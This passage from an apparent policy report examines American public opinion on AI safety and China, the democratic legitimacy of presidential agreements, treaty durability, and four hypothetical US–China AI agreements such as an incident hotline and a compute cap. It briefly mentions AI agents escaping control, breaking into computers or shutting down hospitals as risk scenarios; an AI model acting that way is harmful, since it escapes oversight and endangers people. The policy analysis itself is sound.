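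The Quinnipiac poll is also relevant to what an agreement should cover. Fifty-two percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September seems better suited to agents acting on their own, because an escaped agent threatens both governments, while a government that had ordered a cyberattack would be unlikely to report it.

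### When safety might cost the lead

Four polls include some version of a harder question, whether people would still choose safety if it meant falling behind China. The size of the majority depends on how clearly the question states that trade-off.

In December 2025, pollsters for Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. The question did not specify that careful development would mean losing the US lead, so voters could choose it and still hope to keep the lead.

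Two later polls asked more explicitly about falling behind. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might let China take the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But in a Politico poll in September, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the danger, though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

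| Poll | The cautious choice | Cost stated in that choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Review News, September 2026 | Manage risks and work with China | None | 85% in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | None | About 80% in favour |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Regulate AI more strictly | China might take the lead | Majority in favour |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slow down | The US might fall behind | Split |

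Someone who believes AI could destroy humanity may still oppose slowing down because they expect China to build the dangerous system anyway. In that case, the United States would lose its lead by delaying, and the danger would remain. The last two questions describe restraint by the United States alone. An agreement would slow both countries, so some people who reject falling behind might accept it.

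To support an AI agreement, Americans would have to believe that China would keep its word, and few trust it to. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, only 4 percent had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with rules. In the same poll, about 19 percent at first preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. That share rose to 33 percent after respondents considered the possibility of China leading the world in AI, but half still preferred limits on AI development. Opponents of an agreement could therefore expect to change some minds by talking about China, but they would start from a small minority.

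Many people also agree with both sides of the debate over regulating AI when they hear the arguments separately. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, between 59 and 69 percent agreed with arguments against stifling innovation, and between 77 and 84 percent agreed with arguments for preventing harm, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). A campaign group on either side could have reported a majority by asking only about its own argument.

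### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about beating China than about preventing disasters. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. In the Associated Press poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Yet most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Seventy-five percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats supported the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons.

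Support for talks with China also crosses party lines. Democrats were more favourable in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's poll, but about three quarters of Republicans supported cooperation too. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, reports that 77 percent of Republican voters polled supported Trump directly negotiating AI rules with China. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published that poll while urging the White House to require testing of advanced models. Because the question named Trump, Republicans who trust him may have been expressing support for him more than for the negotiations, and the result cannot show how they would respond to the same plan from a Democratic president.

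Republicans are divided in their attitudes to China in general. The Chicago Council surveyed 2,156 adults between 10 and 21 July, according to Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026). *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 percent wanted to limit the growth of its power. Among Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement, 63 percent wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation.

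MAGA supporters made up 61 percent of the Republicans in that survey, so they strongly influence Republican primaries. Some of them probably also support AI talks led by Trump, since a person can want both to contain a rival and to avoid a disaster with it. Senators who want both, such as James Lankford, may therefore be closer to their voters than those who treat any dealings with Beijing as weakness.

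Age divides Americans even more than party does on some of these questions. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's poll, 46 percent of the oldest voters thought the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development, but only 15 percent of the youngest did. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so politicians have reason to give their views disproportionate weight. If younger people keep their views as they age, agreements with China may become easier to defend.

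### Do voters object to dealing with dictators?

Most Americans know that China is not a democracy, but this does not seem to be a decisive objection to dealing with it. In YouGov's May survey, 57 percent called China's government authoritarian and 3 percent democratic. Fifty-four percent considered China unfriendly or an enemy. Yet only 15 percent wanted a more distant relationship, while 35 percent wanted a closer one.

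These figures imply that at least 42 percent of all respondents called China's government authoritarian without wanting more distance from China, even if everyone who wanted more distance also called it authoritarian. That is almost three quarters of those who described it that way. Some of them were unsure what relationship they wanted, and the totals don't show how many wanted a closer one. Still, few respondents seem to have wanted more distance simply because they considered China's government authoritarian.

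Fear of war may explain part of this. National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China* (July 2025) reported that 70 percent of voters worried more about tensions growing into direct conflict than about the United States failing to stand up to China. The organization is close to the Democratic Party and was criticizing Trump's policy, so it had a reason to frame the question that way. Sagatelova and Guha's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, published by the centrist Democratic think tank Third Way, similarly concludes that voters want cooperation where interests align, but also expect the United States to prevail on its core interests and get concrete benefits.

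In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told American and British respondents about a country developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied whether it was a democracy to isolate the effect of its form of government. Respondents were less willing to attack the democracy, partly because they found it less threatening. This suggests that people care about a country's form of government, but the experiment concerned military strikes. Someone who finds an armed dictatorship more threatening might distrust its promises but also see more need for an agreement with it.

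A similar experiment could test an AI agreement. Half the respondents would read about a warning channel with an authoritarian government, and half about the same channel with a democratic government whose country is equally powerful and has an equal record of keeping promises. A survey question that names China cannot isolate the effect of dictatorship, because people also associate China with trade, Taiwan, spying and the pandemic.

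### The advantage of a hawk

Survey experiments give some support to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks had Americans read about a president, known as either a hawk or a dove, who tried to improve relations with a foreign rival. Conciliation hurt hawks less politically than it hurt doves. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed.

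In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that a dovish president can still win approval for an arms control agreement but has to give sceptics more in return. Barack Obama's spending promises during the New START debate fit their argument.

Respondents in such experiments know only what the researchers tell them about a hypothetical president, while most Americans had firm opinions about Trump long before he began discussing AI with Xi. His party, his changing tone towards China and his supporters' loyalty all affect how they judge an agreement. The poll of Republicans that named Trump cannot separate these influences because it had no comparison group. A better test would ask Republicans about the same deal, attributing it to Trump for some, another Republican for others, and a Democrat for the rest.

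### European opinion

European pollsters have mostly asked about China and AI separately. In April 2023 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled people in eleven EU countries. Forty-three percent saw China as a partner with which Europe had to cooperate, more than saw it as a rival or an adversary. Sixty-two percent wanted their own country to stay neutral if the United States and China went to war over Taiwan.

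Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, ten of them European, asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. These figures measure confidence in each power's rules, and people could distrust China's rules but still want it to accept international ones. Neither survey asked whether Europe should make an agreement with China to reduce AI risks.

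These answers suggest that many Europeans would accept such an agreement in principle but would not want to rely on Chinese regulators to enforce it. That would favour the kind of binding agreement on product testing that the European Parliament could examine, as long as European authorities could check the results themselves. Opinion may also have shifted since 2023. Pew reported in 2026 that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States, so Europeans may be less willing to side with Washington in disputes about AI than American negotiators expect.

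### Approval without much attention

In a July 2026 poll for the news company Puck (2026), only 4 percent of Americans named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country, although 73 percent in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. People can sincerely worry about a danger when a pollster raises it and still vote on prices, immigration or corruption.

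Attention to China is also limited. Only 42 percent of respondents in the NPR poll said they followed news about US–China relations at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy. Many voters know little about the subject. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which side China supported in the war between the United States and Iran. Twenty-nine percent said Iran, which sells much of its oil to China, but 24 percent said the United States and 26 percent were not sure.

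People also know little about the AI competition. A third of Pew's respondents did not know whether the United States or China was ahead in AI, and those with an opinion were three times as likely to name China as the United States. People who believe China already leads may care little about a warning that safety rules would surrender America's lead. They might want to catch up, or they might see an agreement as a way to restrain a stronger competitor. The surveys do not show which reaction is more common.

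Voters pay little attention to the issue, which gives presidents considerable freedom. Trump could set up the incident channel, or later let it lapse, with little fear of objections from voters. Neither party has a strong reputation to protect on AI, since about four in ten adults in the Associated Press poll trusted neither to handle it. Members of Congress who want to keep a warning channel will probably get more help from its users in government and industry than from the large majorities in these polls.

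An accident could change public opinion quickly. If an American AI system shut down hospitals and a call to Beijing helped stop it, voters would have a concrete reason to value the channel. Opponents would have an equally concrete reason to end it if a Chinese system caused the damage and Beijing stayed silent. Most people who told pollsters in September that they favoured working with China had never had to judge an agreement after seeing it succeed or fail.

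## Is an agreement made by the executive alone democratically legitimate?

Whether a president had the right to make an agreement in the public's name depends on how much authority an election gives him and on which decisions he should bring back to the legislature. Polls can show that the agreement is popular, and lawyers can show that it is legal, but neither finding settles that question.

### The case for presidential authority

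John Locke made an early version of the case in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He called a state's power over war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with foreigners "federative". He argued that laws can direct citizens in advance, but the right way to deal with foreigners depends on what they do and how their plans change. He concluded that the public must leave most of these decisions to the "prudence and wisdom" of whoever holds the power.

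AI fits this description well. A legislator writing rules in 2023 for talks with China would probably not have foreseen that hundreds of software agents would break into another company's computers three years later.

Modern defenders of presidential power add a democratic argument. The whole country votes for the president, while each member of Congress answers to one state or district. Voters who dislike an agreement can vote against the president or his party at the next election. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that elections and public opinion restrain modern presidents more than statutes and courts do.

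Franklin Roosevelt made an agreement of this kind in September 1940, when he gave Britain 50 old destroyers in return for leases on naval and air bases without asking Congress to approve the exchange. Britain was under air attack, and a debate in Congress might have taken months. Roosevelt announced the deal immediately, and two months later voters re-elected him.

Hathaway and colleagues explain that Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro think a president can make a binding agreement without authorization from Congress if it complements existing federal law. Congress wrote a version of human control over nuclear launches into law in 2024, so on this view a president might be able to turn the Lima statement into a binding agreement without a vote.

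An agreement made by the executive alone is easiest to defend as democratically legitimate when it is non-binding. Legally, Trump took no choice away from anyone when he agreed to the AI incident channel. Congress can still refuse to fund it or pass a law closing it, and the next president can stop using it.

### Hamilton and Hathaway on sharing the decision

Locke's argument explains why legislators cannot write the terms of an agreement in advance, but not why they should have no vote on the finished text. Alexander Hamilton argued for such a vote in *Federalist, no. 75* (1788). He accepted that the president was the best person to negotiate treaties, but said they were too important, and too much like laws, for the president to make alone.

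Hamilton mainly worried about corruption. He thought a hereditary king has too much at stake in his own country for foreigners to corrupt him easily. But a president serves four years and then returns to private life, so he might betray the country for money or for foreign help with his ambitions. This answers Locke fairly directly, because in Locke's England the king held the federative power.

Elections are a weaker safeguard than the modern argument assumes. A second-term president cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. He may also be tempted by something less crude than a bribe, such as a successful summit after a bad election.

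In *The Case for Replacing Article II Treaties with Ex Post Congressional-Executive Agreements* (2008), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway proposed that both houses of Congress approve agreements by ordinary majorities after the president has negotiated them. In *Treaties' End*, from the same year, she argued that this would bring in the House, which represents people roughly in proportion to their numbers. Congress could also use a single vote to approve an agreement and change American law to carry it out. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a study of how long agreements last, repeats her observation that "virtually no other country" makes international law by two separate procedures.

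Hamilton would have opposed giving the House a vote because he considered it too large and changeable for the steady knowledge, secrecy and speed that foreign affairs require. Those are good reasons to keep its 435 members out of the negotiations, but they hardly apply to a vote on the finished agreement.

A president's promise can also put pressure on Congress, even though Congress remains legally free to refuse. In October 2020 the Trump administration reportedly agreed to restore Sudan's immunity from lawsuits in American courts, which only Congress could do. In return, Sudan would pay hundreds of millions of dollars over the 1998 bombings of two American embassies. According to a summary by Hathaway and colleagues, a side agreement apparently contained the text of the necessary law and let Sudan veto any changes. Congress changed the terms before passing them that December, but refusing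 altogether would have put the victims' compensation at risk. The Sudan agreement was binding, but a political commitment could create similar pressure once the other side had started to do its part.

### What Congress and the public did not see

Voters cannot punish a president for an agreement they have never heard of. Hathaway and colleagues obtained the 5,689 memos that the State Department sent to Congress with unclassified executive agreements between January 1989 and January 2017. They found that:

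- the government's main public series contained only 31 percent of these agreements;
- a private database held 2,027 agreements for which they had no memo, including the 2014 agreement that kept almost 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan;
- 44 percent of the memos cited a law or earlier agreement that expressly authorized international agreements;
- 17 percent cited only laws and other texts that gave no plausible authority for one.

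Some of these figures may exaggerate the problem. The private database may have included some non-binding texts, which the State Department did not have to report. About three quarters of the memos with no plausible authority also cited the president's constitutional powers, which may have been enough to authorize some of the agreements. But Congress seems not to have received many binding agreements that it was legally entitled to see.

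Congress saw even fewer non-binding agreements. For 1989 to 2019, Bradley and colleagues found 112 formal ones in the State Department's yearly digests of significant legal practice, but more than 2,300 in their own incomplete collection. Most of those missing from the digests were probably routine, since regulators often use such agreements to exchange information. The 2022 reporting law also requires the department to decide which non-binding agreements are significant. If the department applies the same standard it used for the digests, Congress will see few of them.

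When that law passed, a statement in the Congressional Record (2022) called accountability to Congress and openness to the public "essential to our democracy." The department has since reported nearly a third of its agreements late. According to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, one agreement from early November 2024 did not reach Congress until the end of March 2025, when a different president was in office. The institute, a libertarian think tank, also points out that even if the department reported promptly, it would only be informing Congress, not asking for its consent.

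### When a minority holds the veto

Stricter approval rules are not always more democratic. Hamilton admitted that supermajority rules tend "to subject the sense of the majority to that of the minority". He defended requiring two thirds of the senators present, but thought that requiring two thirds of all senators would be too strict.

A minority of senators can defeat a treaty. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on disability rights, five votes short of the required two thirds. The 34 senators needed to block a treaty could come from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7 percent of the country's people, but those senators would hardly ever vote together because they represent states as politically different as Vermont and Wyoming.

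A minority of senators has even protected the president's power to act alone. In 1954, senators voted 60 to 31 for a constitutional amendment, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. The amendment would have kept executive agreements from taking effect as domestic law until Congress passed legislation.

Legislative vetoes can have the same effect. Under the original Jackson–Vanik amendment, one house could end a country's trade waiver even if the president and the other house wanted to keep it. The reverse happened with the Iran deal, which survived although majorities in both houses opposed it. Presidents do not always represent a majority either, as when Trump won in 2016 with fewer popular votes than his opponent.

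Hathaway's proposal comes closer to majority rule than any of these procedures, as long as the Senate cannot filibuster the agreement. It would still fall short because Wyoming has as many senators as California.

### Matching approval to the stakes

Requiring a vote on every international agreement would be impractical. Switzerland's government made this argument to its parliament in 2019, after legislators complained that non-binding agreements were weakening their democratic rights. It offered to consult them more often instead, according to Bradley and colleagues.

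A more practical rule is to require more approval when an agreement costs more, is harder to reverse, or changes what private citizens and companies must do. Some governments already apply parts of this rule. Canada requires its Cabinet to approve a non-binding agreement that would cause a major policy shift, although the Cabinet is part of the executive. In 2021 a committee of the British House of Lords asked ministers to report non-binding agreements that are politically or economically important, impose material obligations on British residents, affect human rights, relate directly to a treaty or require significant spending.

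The table applies the rule to some hypothetical agreements with China.

| Agreement | Cost to the US | Can the US reverse it? | Who must act differently? | Reasonable approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accident hotline between diplomats | Small | Yes | Officials | The president, who sends Congress the text |
| Accident reports from AI companies to both governments | Moderate | Future reports only | Companies | An act of Congress |
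| A two-year pause in training the largest models | Very large | Yes, but not the lost time | Companies and their staff | A vote in both houses on the text |
| A copy of an unpublished American model for a Chinese institute | Possibly very large | No | The developer | A vote in both houses before the transfer |

An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to its stakes. A president could hand over the model under a non-binding memorandum, and nobody could take the copy back, while a binding treaty to set up a hotline could let either side leave on six months' notice.

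The rule's main weakness is that someone has to judge the stakes, and a president who wants to avoid a vote will call them low. Letting senior members of either party trigger a review would help. But a president could also divide a large concession into several small ones, so a review would have to consider related agreements together.

Emergencies are another difficulty. Suppose both countries want to stop a particular kind of training immediately because an AI system has escaped. Presidents have sometimes made short-term agreements to preserve the existing situation while they negotiated permanent ones. Congress could let the president alone agree to a mutual 90-day pause and require a vote to extend it. Beijing might dislike the uncertainty, but it would know from the start what the president could promise.

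Congress would also need a way to enforce the rule. The Cato Institute suggests automatically cutting off money for any agreement that the executive reports late, unless Congress votes to restore it. Congress tried something similar in 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, but the executive could recover the money just by sending Congress the text, so it had little reason to be on time.

### Can good results replace consent?

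In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy: people's participation in a decision (input legitimacy) and how well the decision serves their common interests (output legitimacy). An agreement that Congress never approved might still have output legitimacy if it prevented a disaster.

This works best for problems that nearly everyone wants to solve. Hardly any American would lose if China warned the United States about an escaped AI agent. Selling China advanced chips in exchange for that warning is different, because chip companies would gain while other Americans might see the sale as a danger. A good result for the country as a whole would not show that the people bearing the risk had agreed to it.

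Results also come too late to authorize an agreement. Roosevelt's destroyer deal looks wise now partly because Britain held out, which he could not have known in 1940. A hotline's success would be especially hard to see, because if an accident did not lead to war, there would be little evidence that a call had prevented it. People do not always accept the results they can see. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal, but most of the deal's opponents still opposed it.

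Good results can excuse a president for acting without Congress when there was no time to ask, but they are a much weaker excuse when the president had time and expected to lose the vote.

### Secrecy with public permission

Governments have to negotiate partly in private, and some parts of an AI agreement would have to remain secret afterwards. A public warning that described a flaw in an AI system could help criminals exploit it. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a democracy may keep a policy secret only if it justifies the secrecy in public. Voters can allow the police to use unmarked cars, for example, without knowing where each one is.

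The incident channel could meet this standard. Congress could openly debate what the channel should cover, who should run it and which legislators should review the records, while the calls remained secret. Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI is harder to justify this way, because the public does not know whether a text exists or why it would need to be secret.

The reporting law only partly meets Thompson's standard. Congress voted openly for the law's military and intelligence exemption, but it does not automatically receive the exempt texts, so it cannot easily check whether officials are using the exemption properly. When Bradley and colleagues requested the Defense Department's non-binding agreements, the department identified about 6,000 documents. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has estimated the number of secret agreements across the government at 1,000 to 1,800.

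An agreement made by the executive alone can escape democratic accountability if it is kept secret. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt secretly promised Joseph Stalin territory from Japan and port and railway rights in China, in return for joining the war against Japan. Military secrecy was a good reason to hide the plan while the war continued, but the American public learned the terms a year later, after Roosevelt had died, so voters never had a chance to hold him responsible for them.

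### Do opinion polls count as consent?

A president who makes an agreement without a vote in Congress may cite a poll as evidence of public consent. But people who answer a poll usually judge a general idea, not the terms of an agreement. Most voters polled in 2026 thought working with China against catastrophic threats served American security, but few adults wanted American companies to share AI research with Chinese ones. A president could cite the first result to support an agreement that required companies to share that research.

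Consent also has to include the power to refuse. Poll respondents cannot stop an agreement, and they do not choose the question. Swiss voters, by contrast, can reject many important treaties in a referendum. If citizens collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days, the country votes on the published text after a public campaign, and the government cannot ratify the treaty if most voters oppose it.

Polls are still useful evidence. Legislators should know what most voters want before they block an agreement. If a poll describes an agreement fairly and most people reject it, a president will find it hard to claim to have made it on their behalf.

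### Rotten compromises

Some critics object to any agreement with a dictatorship, however many Americans support it. The philosopher Avishai Margalit offers a narrower test in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He defines a rotten compromise as one that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning a regime that rules by cruelty and humiliation. He thinks governments must never make a rotten compromise, even for peace, but may make other compromises, including some unjust ones, with terrible governments.

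Margalit defends the wartime alliance with Stalin against Adolf Hitler. But he condemns the Allies' promise to Stalin to return Soviet citizens whom they had freed from the Germans, because Allied soldiers forced many of them back to prison camps or death.

An AI accident hotline would easily pass Margalit's test, since it would not help Beijing imprison anyone, while an agreement to supply chips for the surveillance of Uyghurs would fail. Joint safety research is harder to judge, because a method that makes AI systems follow their operators' instructions more reliably would also improve a censor's system. But China can run its censorship without American help, and the same method might prevent an accident that harms both countries. Such research looks more like an ordinary compromise than a rotten one, and negotiators could make this clearer by excluding work on monitoring people.

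Majority approval matters for ordinary compromises. Citizens live with both the added safety and whatever they gave up for it, so they or their representatives should decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. But majority approval cannot justify a rotten compromise, because the majority would be accepting suffering on behalf of people who had no vote. State conventions approved the US Constitution, which Margalit considers rotten because of its compromise with slavery, but enslaved people had no say. In October 1938 the British House of Commons voted 366 to 144 for the Munich agreement, another of his examples, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler. The Czechoslovak government had taken no part in the negotiations.

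A legislative debate may help expose a rotten compromise before it takes effect, because opponents have reason to publicize terms that a president would rather not discuss. But if Beijing offered strict limits on dangerous AI in return for a dissident who had fled to the United States, even a unanimous Senate vote would not make it right to send her back.

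## What the cases show about which agreements last

A rival government cares about democratic consent because a promise with support at home may outlast the president who made it. The table lists one agreement or arrangement from each of the nine cases.

| Case | Form of approval | Who could block it | What it asked of each side | After a change of government | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
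| New START | Senate vote, 71–26 | Just over a third of senators voting | Equal ceilings and inspections | Biden extended it; Trump let it expire | Trump wanted a new deal that included China |
| China's yearly trade status | Presidential waiver under a statute | Congress, after 1990 only with the president's signature or over a veto | US: ordinary tariffs. China: assurances on emigration | Every president renewed it; permanent from 2002 | Ending it would have hurt American exporters |
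| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment, with a review by Congress | In practice, two thirds of both houses | Iran: nuclear limits. US: sanctions relief | Trump left in 2018 | Republicans never supported it |
| NASA's disaster-data exchange with China | Agency agreement | Congress, through the budget | Sharing measurements | NASA suspended it in 2011, after Republicans won the House | The Wolf Amendment |
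| US–China science agreement | Executive agreement without a vote | Congress, by passing a law | Joint research on general terms | Presidents of both parties renewed it; narrower since 2024 | Agencies found it useful and chose their own projects |
| EU–China investment agreement | Consent of the European Parliament | The Parliament or the Council | China: market access. EU: keeping its market open | Never took effect | China's sanctions on MEPs |
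| Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Political commitment | Congress, by passing a law | Human control of nuclear decisions | No known breach; the separate AI talks lapsed | Neither side had to change much |
| Trump–Xi channel and military understanding | Political commitments | Congress, by passing a law | Accident warnings; human involvement in military decisions | Not yet tested | Too early to tell |
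| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | None | Funders and participants | Time and frank discussion | Continued under Trump, Biden and Trump again | Private money and no official promises to break |

These cases are not a random sample. Many are well known because politicians fought over them, and historians write less about dull agreements that everyone kept.

### How long treaties and executive agreements survive

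*Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, uses a much larger sample of agreements from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of binding U.S. agreements. An earlier draft covers 7,966 treaties and executive agreements reported between 1982 and 2012.

Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list. He then used survival analysis to estimate how likely an agreement of a given age was to end in the next year. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president in office and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress.

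Nyarko's explanation is that Senate approval takes a lot of political effort to win, so a president who seeks it shows a stronger commitment. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, had similarly argued that treaties are a credible signal that a president intends to comply, because they are hard to get approved.

But an agreement can leave the list because it has served its purpose. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long governments intended each agreement to last. She examined a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end.

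One of her examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both sides accept the quotas, and governments renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Nyarko's method would record each agreement as having ended, although the cooperation continued. He defends this by arguing that governments may choose a short term because they doubt they would keep a longer promise. That is surely true of some agreements, but his data cannot show how many.

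Swaine adds in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the list does not record why an agreement ended. The other country may have withdrawn, which is not evidence about American reliability. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades while everyone ignores it.

Studies disagree on whether democracies keep their promises better than other states. Lisa Martin's book *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argues that involving legislatures early makes promises more credible, because negotiators learn what their legislature will carry out. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon military alliances after a leader with different supporters took power, but that such changes had little effect in democracies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found democracies less likely to come to their allies' aid in war, and attributed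 this to the turnover of leaders and majorities. The last two studies cover alliances between friendly states, so their results don't transfer easily to an agreement between rivals.

### Do presidents send their safest agreements to the Senate?

Treaties might also last longer because presidents use them for agreements that would have lasted anyway.

Treaties can look much more durable than executive agreements even if the Senate's vote does nothing to preserve them. In a hypothetical set of 100 agreements, 50 have support in both parties, and 80 percent of these last twenty years. The other 50 have support in only one party, and 40 percent last. Their legal form makes no difference. If the president sends 40 of the widely supported agreements to the Senate and makes the remaining 60 alone, 32 of the 40 treaties last (80 percent), compared with 28 of the 60 executive agreements (47 percent).

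Nyarko's controls reduce this problem, but they cannot measure how committed a president was or how much support a particular agreement had. The bias can also run the other way, because senators sometimes insist on a treaty in the hope of defeating it. According to Swaine, American senators, not Moscow, insisted on the treaty form for SALT II and for the 2002 treaty on strategic warheads. Moscow could therefore learn more about the Senate than about the president from the form of those agreements.

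### Four explanations

In these cases, formal approval is a poor predictor of which agreements last. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously, but presidents later withdrew from both without asking it. The Senate also approved the UN climate convention unanimously in 1992, and Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave. No other country has ever left the convention, according to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). The science agreement with China was never put to a vote, and it has lasted since 1979 apart from a short lapse.

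However, formal approval may make it easier to rejoin an agreement after leaving it. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so a future president could rejoin the climate convention without a new vote. This would help less with a two-country agreement with China, because a president could not rejoin unless Beijing agreed.

**Support in both parties** does not reliably predict which agreements last. The Iran deal had no Republican support and ended under the next Republican president, but the ABM and INF treaties and the climate convention all began with support in both parties, and presidents later left them too. A vote measures support when an agreement begins, and that support can disappear before a president decides to leave. An agreement's limits can also survive a president's opposition, as when Ronald Reagan campaigned against the SALT II treaty but then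 kept roughly to its limits for years.

**Continuing benefit to each side** explains more. China kept its trade status because American companies profited from it, and NASA and China's space agency still warned each other about possible collisions under the Wolf Amendment. The Iran deal is the hardest case for this explanation, because Iran was observing the limits when Trump withdrew from it. He did not think the deal benefited the United States, and the decision was his. The explanation therefore works only if "benefit" means what the current leader considers a benefit, which is difficult to predict.

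**Ease of compliance** could explain why the Lima statement and the SALT II limits lasted. But the AI talks that Joe Biden began required almost nothing of either government, and they lapsed, as did NASA's exchange of disaster data. Arrangements that are easy to keep can also be easy to drop, because few people lose anything when they end. China's trade status, by contrast, would have been expensive to revoke.

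Whether an agreement lasts seems to depend at least as much on what a country would lose by leaving as on the burdens of staying. An AI agreement would probably last longer if companies, hospitals or military commands came to rely on it and complained when a president threatened to end it.

### Four possible AI agreements

The table applies current American law to four specimen agreements with China.

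| Agreement | Approval probably required | Existing restrictions | How a successor could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | None, if non-binding | The Wolf Amendment, if the White House science office takes part; export controls on technical details | Stop answering |
| Human control over weapons | None for a general pledge; a treaty or statute for binding, militarily significant limits | Few; current law already favours human control of nuclear launches | Drop the pledge, or quietly reinterpret it |
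| Mutual access for safety testing | None for voluntary tests; a statute to compel companies | Export controls, the Entity List, grant conditions and the Wolf Amendment | Revoke licences |
| Cap on training compute | A statute, or a treaty with a statute to enforce it | Export controls on what inspectors see; possibly the arms-limits clause | Withdraw, then stop enforcing the law or ask Congress to repeal it |

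**The hotline** would need no vote, but the administration would probably have to report a written civilian version to Congress. Under its rules, the State Department judges whether a non-binding text is significant by considering its importance to relations with another country and its interest to Congress or the public, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI hotline with China would meet both criteria. The defence exemption might cover AI warnings sent under the memorandum on military crisis communications, which the two governments agreed in September to sign, according to CBS News.

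**The pledge on weapons** would be the easiest to abandon without anyone noticing. Koremenos notes that monitoring lets states answer a breach in kind even if an agreement contains no formal punishment. Neither the United States nor China could do this if the other broke the pledge by changing a software setting inside its weapons, because it couldn't see the change. If a president announced a new policy, Congress could at least object.

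**Access for testing** depends heavily on companies because they own the models. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. A president could license exchanges that companies wanted, but would probably need a statute to force unwilling companies to take part. Trump has shown little interest, saying in September, "I'm not looking to open it up," because he believed the United States was well ahead. A successor could revoke the licences quickly, but could not take back what Chinese testers had already learned.

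A compute cap would limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give figures. Their strict limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, a thousandfold difference. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, 1,000 chips would reach the lower limit in a month, while 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the higher one. The lower cap would therefore affect many more companies.

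No existing statute clearly lets a president forbid American companies from training large models, so a promise by the president alone would be very hard to carry out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also place inspectors at training sites. A developer in Texas might need an export licence before showing controlled technical information to a Chinese inspector. If the cap on training also covered the Pentagon's own models, it might count as a limit on armaments. One statute could approve the agreement, bind the companies and permit the inspections, but it would have to pass both houses of Congress.

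### Options for Congress

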